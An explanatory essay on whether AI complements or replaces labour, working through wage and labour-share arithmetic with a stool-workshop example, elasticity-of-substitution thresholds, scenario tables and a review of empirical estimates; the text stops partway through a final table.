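# AI that complements labour and AI that replaces it: does the distinction predict where wage income falls first?

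## Capital, labour and wage income

Economists sort the inputs to production into labour and capital. Labour is human work, and capital is everything else productive that someone owns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell gives the examples of the chair and scissors in a barber's shop and the equipment in a factory. Chips, software and trained AI models are also capital.

Some capital, such as a barber's scissors, makes the people who work with it more valuable to an employer. Other capital, such as a ticket machine at a railway station, does work that people used to do for pay. To be useful in practice, the distinction should help predict which AI systems will reduce wage income first, whose wage income will fall, and whether it will fall through lost jobs or lower pay.

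### How a wage gets its level

Suppose a workshop makes stools on two lathes, and each stool sells for $20 more than its materials cost. One worker makes 12 stools a day. A second worker raises the total to 22, a third to 29 and a fourth to 34. Each new worker adds less than the one before because more people have to share the same two lathes. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from using one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. The fourth worker's marginal product is five stools a day, worth $100. A fifth worker would add three stools, worth $60.

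In a competitive labour market, where many employers want the same workers and workers can move between them, all four workers earn that $100 a day. An employer who paid $80 would lose staff to a neighbouring workshop that could offer $90 and still gain $10 a day on each hire. An employer who had to pay $110 would do better with three workers. The first worker added 12 stools, but the four are interchangeable. Whichever one leaves, the workshop loses five stools, so none can hold out for more than $100. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, use the same rule in a model of AI and the US economy. Firms in the model hire workers and rent machines until the marginal product of each equals its price. Actual pay can be below this benchmark, for example in a town with a single large employer.

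If the workshop buys two more lathes of the same type, four workers can make 44 stools a day and three can make 37, so the fourth worker's marginal product rises from five stools to seven. If only one workshop does this, the going wage barely moves and the owner hires more people at about $100. If every workshop in the region does it, and the number of workers and the price of a stool stay the same, employers bid the wage up to $140. Trammell similarly observes that hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them, and that hands gain value when hammers are plentiful.

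The results depend on the machine. The table adds lathes that do part of the turning unattended, and nearly automatic lathes that leave a person little to do except load the wood. Within each row, all the workshops have the same equipment and four workers each.

| Equipment | Stools a day, 3 workers | Stools a day, 4 workers | Daily pay | Wage income | Value of output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
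| Two lathes | 29 | 34 | $100 | $400 | $680 | 59% |
| Four lathes | 37 | 44 | $140 | $560 | $880 | 64% |
| Partly automatic lathes | 54 | 60 | $120 | $480 | $1,200 | 40% |
| Nearly automatic lathes | 60 | 64 | $80 | $320 | $1,280 | 25% |

### Four outcomes that people run together

Public argument about AI and work tends to mix up four quantities. Employment is the number of people in work. Hourly pay is what they earn per hour. Wage income is the number of people in work times their average earnings, so it can fall if either does. The labour share is wage income as a fraction of all income, with the rest going to the owners of capital.

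Wage income can rise while the labour share falls, as the partly automatic lathes show. Compared with the original workshop, employment is unchanged, pay is up by a fifth and wage income is up by $80 a day. But the labour share has dropped from 59 to 40 per cent, because output grew by 76 per cent and most of the increase went to the owners of the lathes, whose income rose from $280 to $720 a day.

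By definition, pay equals output per worker times the labour share. In the original workshop that is $170 × 0.59, or $100, and with the partly automatic lathes it is $300 × 0.40, or $120. Pay falls only when the labour share shrinks by a larger factor than output per worker grows, as it does with the nearly automatic lathes ($320 × 0.25 = $80). *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic, uses the same identity throughout.

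The nearly automatic lathes also show that wage income can fall through lower pay or through lost jobs. If pay is free to fall, all four workers stay on at $80 and wage income is $320. If the owner cannot or will not pay less than $100, the fourth worker loses the job, because that worker now adds only four stools, worth $80 in total. If the third still adds five, three people remain at $100 each and wage income is $300. The technology is the same in both cases. The outcomes differ because of how readily pay adjusts, which depends on employers, contracts and labour law. Korinek and colleagues cite evidence that employers reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it in money terms, whereas the pay of new hires moves almost one for one with productivity. If so, people who keep their jobs would see little change at first, and the losses would come through layoffs, reduced hiring and lower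 pay in displaced workers' next jobs.

The same paper gives figures for a whole economy. It divides workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), where AI can do or assist with some tasks, and all other occupations, which AI does not directly affect. It follows three scenarios from 2026 to 2030. Unless a row is marked otherwise, the figures below are percentage differences from the same economy without AI.

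| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| Average pay | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| Pay, cognitive occupations | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Pay, all other occupations | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Cognitive employment (% change since mid-2026) | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Wage income, all workers | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
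| Wage income, cognitive occupations | −0.3 | −4.6 | −31.0 |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, average pay is almost 10 per cent higher, but total wage income hardly changes because fewer people are in work (1.097 × 88.1/96.2 ≈ 1.005). Cognitive occupations lose almost a third of their wage income, while everyone else gains. In the substantial scenario, cognitive occupations lose 4.6 per cent, almost entirely through lower employment, since their pay is only 0.3 per cent lower.

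"Lower" here means lower than it would have been without AI. Pay in the no-AI economy grows by about 1.7 per cent a year, so a cognitive worker in the substantial scenario still earns more in 2030 than in 2026. Even in the extreme scenario, that worker's pay ends only slightly below its 2026 level. AI can therefore lower a worker's pay relative to the no-AI economy even while that pay rises, so the loss is hard to see in raw wage data.

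Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, and some of the results follow closely from the assumptions. For instance, they assume that the AI system does the task outright in 50, 75 and 90 per cent of uses respectively. They also leave out advances in robotics, which helps explain why plumbers and nurses do so well. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, reports that some economists who read a draft doubted whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, and that some regarded the extreme case as a thought experiment.

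### Why AI counts as capital

Most spending on AI buys durable assets. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces the money through the US national accounts. When a company builds a data centre and fills it with chips, the accounts record the spending as investment. The owner rents computing capacity to AI developers, who sell access to their models by volume of text or by monthly subscription. Those sales are services. A household's subscription counts as consumption, and a firm's counts as an input to its production.

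*Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, recommends classifying AI as a type of computer software, which is a fixed asset. A firm that licenses an AI system acquires an asset if it expects to use the system for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. If it makes regular payments without a long-term contract, it is buying a service. The OECD notes that there is still no standard definition of AI investment as a separate asset, so the spending is recorded under computer equipment, software and research.

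A law firm that pays a monthly fee for a model owns no AI capital, but its fee becomes income for others. Part of it goes to the developer's staff, and the rest to suppliers and to the owners of the developer, the data centre and the chips. If the fee replaces a paralegal's salary, income has moved from wages towards capital, even though the AI assets are on other companies' books.

Classifying AI as capital does not establish whether it makes workers more valuable or does their work. The working group's guidance describes AI as a program designed to run without people or "intended to replace human intervention". But one of its examples is Stitch Fix, a clothing service whose software helps human stylists choose what to send each customer.

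Luduvice and Pinheiro try to measure how much of this capital exists. They estimate that the price of AI hardware, adjusted for performance, fell by 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024. They then add up each year's investment at those adjusted prices and write off 15.6 per cent of the existing stock a year for wear and obsolescence. By this method, the AI capital stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars, but was still worth less than 5 per cent of the country's stock of buildings and other structures. The estimate is rough because the investment figures track money flowing into AI companies, including share sales and mergers, and mergers add no new machines.

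### Two opposed forecasts

Luduvice and Pinheiro open their paper with two public forecasts from opposite ends of the debate. The first is from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in May 2025, he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He reasoned that although people were then using AI models mostly for help with their work, companies would move towards having the models do the work, perhaps within a couple of years.

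Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, replied to Dario Amodei in July 2025 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025). Huang expected some people to lose their jobs but forecast more jobs overall, every one of them "augmented by AI". He conceded that Amodei would be "absolutely correct" if humanity had no new ideas and needed no more output than it already had, because more productive workers would then mean fewer workers. Huang argued that people have always found more to do.

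The table for the stool workshop assumes that buyers will take 60 stools a day as readily as 34. If they wanted only 34, a workshop with partly automatic lathes would need just two of its four workers. The same machine can therefore raise pay or halve employment, depending on demand for what it makes. The two executives disagree mostly about demand.

Huang's example of long-haul truck drivers raises another difficulty. Huang imagined trucks driving themselves between cities while the drivers took short local routes and slept at home. AI would then do all the long-haul driving. The drivers would benefit only if there were enough local routes for them, and the pay on those routes would depend on how many former long-haul drivers competed for them.

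Both forecasts are about employment, and neither determines what happens to wage income. Amodei described a possible economy growing at 10 per cent a year in which 20 per cent of people have no job. If unemployment rose from 4 to 20 per cent, the number of people in work would fall by a sixth, and a 20 per cent rise in pay for the rest would leave total wage income unchanged. The larger workforce Huang predicts could earn less per head. Amodei's forecast is easier to refute because its window closes in May 2030. Huang has given no date, and in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), predicted only that more people would be working at the end of this industrial revolution than at its beginning.

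Huang has kept to this position. In July 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the Nvidia chief had told start-up founders that AI would automate many tasks and change every job. Amodei's position has changed, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Fortune*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he argued that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 per cent and produce about ten times as much. By June he was again warning of large and lasting job losses. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the scenarios paper, wrote in July that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the US labour market, though hiring of young workers in the most exposed occupations had softened.

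## Complement or substitute: the elasticity and its two thresholds

Dario Amodei has called AI a substitute for labour, and Jensen Huang expects it to augment every job. Neither term specifies how easily AI can replace labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ between AI and labour is above 1, more AI lowers labour's share of income. But in one standard model, pay falls only when σ is above about 3, and it does not fall at all if buildings and equipment can grow along with AI.

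### What σ measures

The elasticity σ is the percentage by which employers increase the number of machines per worker when pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the cost of renting a machine. If σ is 0.5, the ratio rises by half a per cent; if σ is 2, it rises by 2 per cent. If σ is zero, employers never change the ratio. A barber, for example, can use only one pair of scissors at a time, however cheap scissors become. If σ is infinite, machines and workers are perfect substitutes. An employer can swap them at a fixed rate, say one machine for three clerks, and gives all the work to whichever is cheaper at that rate.

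The elasticity also determines how relative prices respond to a change in quantities. If an economy acquires 10 per cent more machines per worker, employers will use them all only if rents fall relative to pay, by roughly 10/σ per cent. With σ at 0.5, rents have to fall by about 17 per cent relative to pay, which outweighs the extra machines, so the owners' income shrinks relative to wages. With σ at 2, rents fall by only 5 per cent and the owners' income grows relative to wages. Capital is a gross complement to labour when σ is below 1, so its growth raises the labour share, and a gross substitute when σ is above 1, so its growth lowers the labour share.

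Economists usually write this as a constant-elasticity (CES) production function:

Y = A [b K^ρ + (1 − b) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is general efficiency and b is the weight of capital in production. "Constant" means that σ stays the same however much capital the economy has. The older Cobb–Douglas function is the special case σ = 1, in which the shares of income going to capital and labour never change. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), that was its weakness, because it ruled out in advance any technology that benefits capital at labour's expense.

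The table applies the CES formula to an economy where labour starts with two-thirds of income and capital per worker rises by 10 per cent.

| σ | Rent relative to pay | Labour share (66.7% before) | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −17% | 68.8% | +6.3% |
| 1 | −9% | 66.7% | +3.2% |
| 2 | −5% | 65.6% | +1.6% |
| 5 | −2% | 65.0% | +0.7% |
| Infinite | 0 | 64.5% | 0 |

Pay does not fall in any row, even for perfect substitutes.

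### Why pay cannot fall with only two inputs

The last column is an example of a general result. Acemoglu (2024) proves in *Capital and Wages* that more capital never lowers the wage if capital and labour are the only inputs, markets are competitive, technology stays the same and production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.

The proof takes two lines. Let k be capital per worker, f(k) output per worker and f′(k) the marginal product of capital, which is also its rent. With constant returns, the two inputs' earnings add up to the whole of output, so the wage is what remains after paying for capital:

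w = f(k) − k f′(k)

Each extra unit of k changes the wage w by −k f″(k), where f″(k) is the change in capital's marginal product as capital accumulates. Diminishing returns make f″(k) negative or zero, so the wage rises or stays the same.

In the stool workshop, going from two lathes to four raised the value of four workers' output from $680 to $880 a day. The new lathes competed with the old ones, so the rent on each fell from $140 to $80. The owners' income therefore rose by only $40, from $280 to $320, and the other $160 went to the workers. A new machine earns no more than it adds to output, and it also reduces what the existing machines earn. With only two inputs, the income that owners lose on the existing machines must go to workers.

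The weak point is the assumption that technology stays the same. Replacing two old lathes with two nearly automatic ones changed the technology, and pay fell to $80. Acemoglu's main concern is that more capital and new technology may come together, because abundant capital gives companies more reason to develop and adopt methods that use capital in place of people. If that response is strong enough, a larger capital stock lowers pay even with two inputs. In his model of long-run growth, a higher saving rate reduces wages at first and can slow their later growth, although wages still rise in the long run.

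### A third input adds a second threshold

With three inputs, the gains from one can go to another without passing through labour. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, works this out for AI. In the model, AI capital and hours of work combine into a bundle, with elasticity σ between them. The bundle then combines with physical capital, meaning buildings, vehicles and ordinary equipment, according to the Cobb–Douglas formula. Physical capital therefore always receives the same fraction of income, α, which is about a third. Write B for the bundle and K for physical capital:

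Y = K^α × B^(1−α)

Let s be AI's share of what the bundle earns. If companies pay $90 in wages for every $10 they pay for AI, s is 0.1. When the amount of AI rises by 1 per cent while hours and physical capital stay the same, pay changes for two reasons.

- The bundle grows by s per cent while hours do not, so labour becomes scarcer within it. An hour's value, measured in units of the bundle, rises by s/σ per cent. The harder it is for AI to stand in for people, the larger this gain.
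- More of the bundle now has to share the same buildings and equipment. Each unit of the bundle is worth less, by αs per cent.

The net change in pay, in per cent, is

s/σ − αs = s(1/σ − α)

which is negative only when σ is greater than 1/α, or about 3.

Output rises by (1 − α)s per cent. The change in the labour share is the change in pay minus the change in output, s(1/σ − α) − (1 − α)s, which simplifies to −s(1 − 1/σ). This is negative whenever σ is greater than 1. When σ is between 1 and 3, more AI raises pay but lowers the labour share.

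The table uses s = 0.1 and α = 1/3, which gives labour 60 per cent of all income at the start. The first three results are for 10 per cent more AI, and the last two are for ten times as much. An increase that large is plausible, since Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that US AI capital grew roughly fortyfold from 2018 to 2024.

| σ | Output, +10% AI | Pay, +10% AI | Labour share, +10% AI | Pay, 10 × AI | Labour share, 10 × AI |
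|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.7% | +0.8% | +0.1% | +17% | +2% |
| 1 | +0.7% | +0.7% | 0 | +17% | 0 |
| 2 | +0.7% | +0.2% | −0.5% | +7% | −18% |
| 3 | +0.7% | 0 | −0.7% | 0 | −27% |
| 5 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.8% | −7% | −35% |

The labour-share columns show percentage changes in the share itself, so −18 per cent takes it from 60 to about 49 per cent of income. Hours stay the same in the model, so pay and wage income change by the same percentage. Where employers cannot cut pay, a negative figure would mean lost jobs instead.

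The effects on pay are small compared with the effects on shares. With σ at 5, ten times as much AI lowers pay by 7 per cent and labour's share by more than a third. Yango's example uses σ = 2 and an AI share of about 0.2, twice the share in the table. In that example, ten per cent more AI raises output by 1.4 per cent and pay by 0.35 per cent, and lowers the labour share by 1 per cent.

Yango also distinguishes two meanings of "substitute". If a company has to produce a fixed amount, more AI lets it use fewer hours of work, whatever σ is, so its manager is right to see AI as replacing people. But this does not determine what happens to pay, because companies can also produce more. If σ is below 1/α, AI raises the value of an additional hour of work, and competing employers will bid up pay.

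### How firm is the figure of 3?

The second threshold depends on how easily the bundle can substitute for physical capital, such as buildings and equipment. The Cobb–Douglas formula sets that elasticity, σₒ, at 1, but Yango also solves the model for other values. Pay falls when σ is greater than σₒ/α, where α now stands for physical capital's share at the starting point. The threshold is about 3.6 when σₒ is 1.2, 2.4 when it is 0.8, and 1.5 when it is 0.5. In the last case, the threshold for the labour share also falls, from 1 to 0.75. σₒ would be low in a warehouse whose building can handle only so many parcels a day. Software that does the clerks' work would then add little to output, and the clerks would compete with it for a fixed amount of business.

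Yango concludes that the pay-reducing region lies outside the range of existing estimates, because most studies put σ between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.7, and even the high estimates are about 1.3. But those studies measure capital in general, and few economists have estimated σ for AI. The same estimates also weaken the argument when applied to σₒ. If physical capital is as hard to replace as most of the studies imply, σₒ is 0.4 to 0.7 and the threshold drops to between 1.2 and 2.1. Yango's baseline of σ = 2 would then lie above most of that range. Yango does report that, at σ = 2, AI lowers pay if σₒ is below about two-thirds.

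### When buildings and equipment can grow too

In the model, workers lose only because they have to share a fixed stock of physical capital. With σ at 5, pay fell by 0.1 per cent while the rent on buildings and equipment rose by 0.7 per cent, which gives investors a reason to build more. If they build until the rent returns to its starting level, physical capital grows in step with output, a unit of the bundle keeps its value, and the −αs term disappears. The change in pay becomes s/σ, which is positive for every finite σ. For 10 per cent more AI and s = 0.1, pay rises by 1.1 per cent with σ at 0.9, 0.5 per cent with σ at 2, and 0.2 per cent with σ at 5. At the limit of perfect substitution, pay does not change. The labour share falls by as much as before.

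Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, reach this conclusion for any improvement in technology, without choosing a particular formula. Their simplest case has one good, one kind of worker, constant returns, competitive markets and a constant interest rate. If r is the interest rate and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, wages are what remains of output after paying for capital:

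wages = Y − (r + δ)K

If a new technology raises output by a small amount G from the same inputs, the whole of G goes to wages. Companies may also change how much capital they use, but the last unit of capital adds exactly its cost to output, so a small change in capital does not affect what is left for wages. For example, if an economy with output of 100, a capital stock of 300 and wages of 60 adopts a technology that adds 2 to output, wages rise to 62, or by 3.3 per cent.

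This is consistent with the nearly automatic lathes cutting pay, because each workshop had two of them and could not get more. The two new lathes together brought in $960 a day, compared with $280 for the old pair. If anyone could rent a new lathe for the old price of $140 a day, new workshops would open and compete for workers. Two lathes and four workers make stools worth $1,280 a day, so an owner who paid $280 in rent could afford to pay each worker $250. Pay would rise to at least that level if the price of stools did not change. Pay would end up above the original $100 as long as a new lathe rented for less than about $440 a day. At a much higher rent, no workshop would have given up its old lathes.

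According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon published the simple version of this idea in a 1965 book, before the modern proofs. Simon began by asking why horses had lost their jobs, and saw one way for progress to reduce real wages. A new method would have to need so much more capital per unit of output that capital became scarce and interest rates rose sharply.

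With many goods and many kinds of worker, Caselli and Manning's results are weaker. At least one kind of worker must gain. The average wage rises if the price of investment goods, such as machines and buildings, does not rise relative to consumer goods. Most data show this relative price falling, and the steep fall in the cost of AI hardware suggests the same. If people can move freely between occupations, everyone gains, because pay differences between occupations stay the same and all wages move together. Workers who cannot move may lose a great deal. The results compare an economy before a technology arrives with the same economy after it has fully adjusted, and leave out the years in between.

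### When capital does not keep up

Most of the disagreement is about whether the interest rate stays constant. In the example above, suppose demand for capital pushes the interest rate up by one percentage point. The owners of 300 units of capital then receive 3 more, but the technology adds only 2, so wages fall from 60 to 59. Caselli and Manning regard this case as hypothetical because they see no particular reason for technology to change how patient people are. In standard models, interest rates depend on that patience and on economic growth.

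In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) explain why automation can raise interest rates even if people's patience never changes. In their model, families build up fortunes and occasionally lose them, for example by spending the money or dying without passing it on. People will hold more wealth in total only if it earns a higher return. Automation increases the demand for capital, so the return rises permanently, and the owners of capital receive part of the gain that would otherwise have gone to wages. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return to investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points after 1980, while interest rates on US government debt fell. In their simulation of the automation of routine jobs since 1980, real wages decline at the bottom and in the middle of the distribution.

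In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) show how much the assumption about capital supply matters by running the same change through a model of the EU economy twice. Capital takes over a further 5 per cent of tasks in private business and 2.5 per cent in public services, at an initial saving of 20 per cent on each task. If companies can rent as much capital as they like at a constant price, wages rise by 2.8 per cent. If the capital stock cannot grow, wages fall by 9 to 10 per cent. Bastani and colleagues treat these as opposite extremes, and note that a constant price may be too generous an assumption for the EU as a whole, because automation in many countries at once could raise the price of capital worldwide.

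The real economy probably starts nearer to the second case and moves towards the first. In Yango's simulation, when AI becomes more productive, households at first save about as much as before, so the extra investment in AI reduces investment in buildings and ordinary equipment. Physical capital shrinks for a while before it recovers. Pay still rises because σ is 2 in the simulation, but with a σ close to the threshold, the temporary shortage of physical capital could push pay down.

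The supply of some inputs cannot grow much at any price. Caselli and Manning give the example of a rare earth that robots need. Its owners, rather than workers, could then collect the gains from better robots. Land or a limited supply of electricity would have the same effect. Pay can also fall if new technology weakens competition and lets companies raise prices further above costs. For AI, these conditions may matter more than σ, because AI needs chips, power and data centres, and their supply may be limited.

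### A falling labour share and rising pay

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, look for a falling labour share alongside rising pay in historical data. They start from the same identity as Korinek and colleagues, with output measured per hour, and ask which labour share, λ, maximises pay. Workers would earn nothing if λ were zero, and output per hour would be low if λ were 1, because machines would contribute nothing. Autor and Kausik prove that, with competition and constant returns, the pay-maximising share depends only on capital per worker. An economy whose labour share is above that level can raise pay by automating more.

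They then fit a CES function to US data for 1954–2019, and to data for eleven other rich countries that mostly run from 1995 to 2021. They estimate that all twelve labour shares are above the pay-maximising level. For the United States, a 1 per cent fall in the labour share goes with 2.4 per cent higher pay. The US share fell by about 0.1 per cent a year, and Autor and Kausik calculate that this produced about 16 per cent of real wage growth. Better technology and more capital per hour account for most of the rest. In the other eleven countries the labour share rose slightly, and by their estimate this held pay growth back by about 6 per cent.

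Their estimate of σ for the United States is 0.92, which makes capital in general a gross complement. By the definition above, more capital should have raised the labour share, but the labour share fell. They reconcile the two by arguing that automation changes the weight b in the production function as well as the quantity K. Economists can therefore find that capital is a complement to labour even while machines are taking over workers' tasks.

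The 16 per cent figure depends on Autor and Kausik's assumption that technology and investment caused the whole fall in the labour share, which may not hold. They acknowledge that if some of the fall came from companies gaining market power over their customers or staff, that part lowered pay. The data also end in 2019, before companies began to use generative AI widely.

A more technical problem is that the result depends on the units of measurement. In the simplest case, with σ = 1, the formula for the percentage change in pay when the labour share rises by 1 per cent reduces to 1 − λ ln k, where k is capital per hour. If λ is 0.6 and each hour of work uses $200 of capital, the formula gives 1 − 0.6 × 5.3, or −2.2, so a falling labour share raises pay. If we write the $200 as 0.2 thousand dollars, the logarithm becomes −1.6 and the formula gives +2.0, so a falling labour share lowers pay,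 although the economy is the same. This happens because the formula holds general efficiency, A, constant while the labour share moves, and what counts as constant efficiency depends on the units of capital. The theorem still holds, but the 16 per cent is weak evidence. The models are better evidence that pay can rise while labour's share falls, and so is the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, when the labour share declined.

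### Three substitutes in a different order

Wage income need not fall first where AI is the closest substitute for labour, that is, where σ is highest. Three invented industries illustrate this. Each has its own AI and its own workers, who cannot leave, and sells its output at a fixed price. In all three, σ is well above 1, so AI is a gross substitute for labour. The figures are for 10 per cent more AI and come from the formulas above, with α at one-third.

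| Industry | σ | AI's share of the bundle (s) | Labour share | Pay, physical capital fixed | Pay, physical capital grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.02 | −0.2% | −0.03% | +0.04% |
| B | 4 | 0.30 | −2.3% | −0.25% | +0.75% |
| C | 2 | 0.30 | −1.5% | +0.50% | +1.50% |

AI substitutes for labour most closely in industry A, but pay there hardly changes because companies use so little AI. Industry B has a slightly lower σ, but its pay falls about nine times as much as A's while buildings and equipment stay the same. Once buildings and equipment grow, B's workers gain far more than A's. In industry C, pay rises in both cases, even though its labour share falls much faster than A's.

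Managers in all three industries could truthfully say that AI was doing work their staff used to do. Calling AI a substitute would therefore not be enough to predict whose wage income would fall first. A high σ makes a fall in pay possible, but predicting the order would also require knowing how much AI each industry already used, how fast that was growing, and how soon the buildings, equipment and power that go with it could expand.

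## What the data say about the elasticity

Economists have estimated σ for ordinary capital for more than sixty years, and most of their results are below 1. A recent estimate for AI is 0.89. At that value, more AI should raise pay and leave labour's share of income almost unchanged. Yet in the autumn of 2026 the US labour share was at its lowest since records began in 1947. Either something other than AI is pushing the share down, or a σ estimated on past data does not predict AI's effects well.

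### Sixty years of estimates

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. For the whole economy in the long run, they put σ between 0.45 and 0.87 and reject the Cobb–Douglas value of 1. Most estimates for single industries are close to the economy-wide figure.

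Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, find a lower elasticity. The 3,186 estimates they gathered average 0.9, but they attribute much of that to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and methods that ignore how much capital firms would choose to use. After they correct for these problems, the average is 0.3.

In Yango's model, AI lowers pay only when its own elasticity, σ, is above a threshold that depends on σₒ, the elasticity for buildings and equipment. The threshold is 2.6 if σₒ is 0.87 and 0.9 if σₒ is 0.3.

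Knoblach and colleagues find that the studies disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about technology. The CES formula shows why. It implies that capital's income relative to wages is

rK / wL = [b/(1 − b)] × (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

where r is the rent on capital, w is the wage and b is the weight of capital in production. Suppose capital per worker rises by 20 per cent over a decade and capital's income rises by 5 per cent relative to wages. An economist who assumes that b stayed the same will calculate a σ of 1.37 and call capital a gross substitute. Another, who thinks automation raised b/(1 − b) by 10 per cent, will calculate 0.80 and call it a gross complement. Both have used the same data correctly.

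Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, avoid the problem by comparing individual factories. Plants in high-wage and low-wage parts of the United States can buy much the same machines, so differences in how many machines they use per worker reflect σ more than b. They then account for customers switching from labour-heavy plants to machine-heavy ones when wages rise, which makes substitution easier for the sector than for any one plant. They estimate that σ for US manufacturing is 0.5 to 0.7 and has fallen slightly since 1970. With σ below 1, more capital would have raised labour's share of manufacturing income. The share fell, so they attribute the decline to changes in technology, as Autor and Kausik do for the whole economy.

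### Piketty's higher figure

The best-known estimate above 1 is from the economist Thomas Piketty. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), he reports that wealth in rich countries has grown much faster than income since about 1970, while capital's share of income has also risen. If capital had been a gross complement, its return should have fallen by enough to shrink its share. Piketty therefore infers a σ of 1.3 to 1.6. In the CES formula, for example, σ is about 1.5 if capital doubles relative to income and its share rises from 20 to 25 per cent.

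One objection concerns depreciation. Piketty measures income after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out capital, whereas most of the studies that Knoblach and colleagues review measure it before. The two elasticities are related by

net σ = gross σ × r/(r + δ) × Y/(Y − δK)

where r is now the return after depreciation and δ is the depreciation rate. If r and δ are both 5 per cent and the capital stock is three years' output, a net σ of 1.5 corresponds to a gross σ of about 2.5. Piketty's figure is then several times the usual estimates, and the economist Matthew Rognlie made this one of the main criticisms of the book.

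Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) also finds that housing accounts for the long-run rise in capital's net share. Much of the growth in wealth came from rising house prices, which do not add to the quantity of capital. Suppose that in the example above, the real quantity of capital fell by 10 per cent relative to output, with higher prices making up the difference. A rise in capital's share from 20 to 25 per cent would then imply a σ of about 0.3, because capital would be earning more as it became scarcer.

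*AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) takes the work of Karabarbounis and Neiman as a starting point. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the worldwide fall in the labour share since the 1980s to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. This explanation requires a σ above 1, and they estimate it at about 1.25. Their estimate does not rely on the value of wealth, but it comes from comparing countries, which is one of the practices that Gechert and colleagues blame for high estimates.

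AI has revived the dispute. Trammell, writing with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, thinks Piketty was probably wrong about the past but could be right about a future in which machines do all the work. A reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, says the key technological question is how strongly firms respond when equipment becomes cheaper relative to wages. The historical evidence favours Piketty's critics, but it covers only machines that needed people to work with them.

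### An estimate for AI

Luduvice and Pinheiro, in an August 2026 study at the Cleveland Fed, try to measure σ for AI itself. They had to build their own price series because the US national accounts have no separate entry for AI hardware. Using just over fifty chips with known launch prices, they estimated how price varies with processing speed, memory, power draw and year of release. The effect of the year gives the price of a chip of constant quality. With 2019 set to 1, that price was 10.7 in 2013 and 0.34 in 2024, a fall of 97 per cent, or about 27 per cent a year. The equivalent fall in the computer boom of 1990–2001 was 77 per cent.

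Luduvice and Pinheiro find a large fall in chip prices over the whole period, whichever way they adjust for quality, but the fall since 2019 is less certain. When they adjust only for processing speed, a chip launched in 2024 costs about as much as one from 2019. Prices fall after 2019 only when they also adjust for memory.

Luduvice and Pinheiro's series for the stock of AI capital, which is based on these prices, is too short to estimate σ, so they use official figures for computers and peripherals. That category includes AI servers but also office PCs.

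The model first combines the work of college graduates with equipment, then adds AI, then the work of people without degrees, and finally buildings. The elasticity of substitution (σ) in the last step is set at 1.

| Inputs | Estimated σ |
|---|---|
| Graduates and equipment | 0.24 |
| AI and the bundle of graduates and equipment | 0.89 |
| That larger bundle and workers without degrees | 2.7 |

Luduvice and Pinheiro use data from 1963 to 2024 and choose the parameters that best reproduce several facts, including labour's share of income and the ratio of graduates' total pay to other workers'. They also assume that investors move money until every kind of capital earns the same return, and this assumption has the most influence on their estimate of σ for AI. If companies buy many more computers and the return on them drops steeply, other inputs must be hard to replace with computers. The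 estimated drop is just steep enough to put σ below 1.

The weight of AI in production, meaning its share of what the graduates' bundle earns, is 2.4 per cent. In the model, AI receives 1.3 per cent of the economy's total income, compared with 16.7 per cent for equipment. Because AI's share is so small, σ has little effect on how income is divided. By the CES formula, ten times as much AI, with the other inputs fixed, would reduce AI's share of the bundle from 2.4 to 1.8 per cent. Graduates and the owners of equipment would divide the difference.

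Luduvice and Pinheiro also simulate two changes that people might both describe as "more AI". In one, the price of AI capital halves. In the other, AI's weight doubles from 2.4 to 4.8 per cent, which could represent AI taking over more tasks or executives insisting on wider use. They compare the economy before each change with the economy after it has fully adjusted.

| | Output | AI capital | Graduates' pay relative to other workers' |
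|---|---|---|---|
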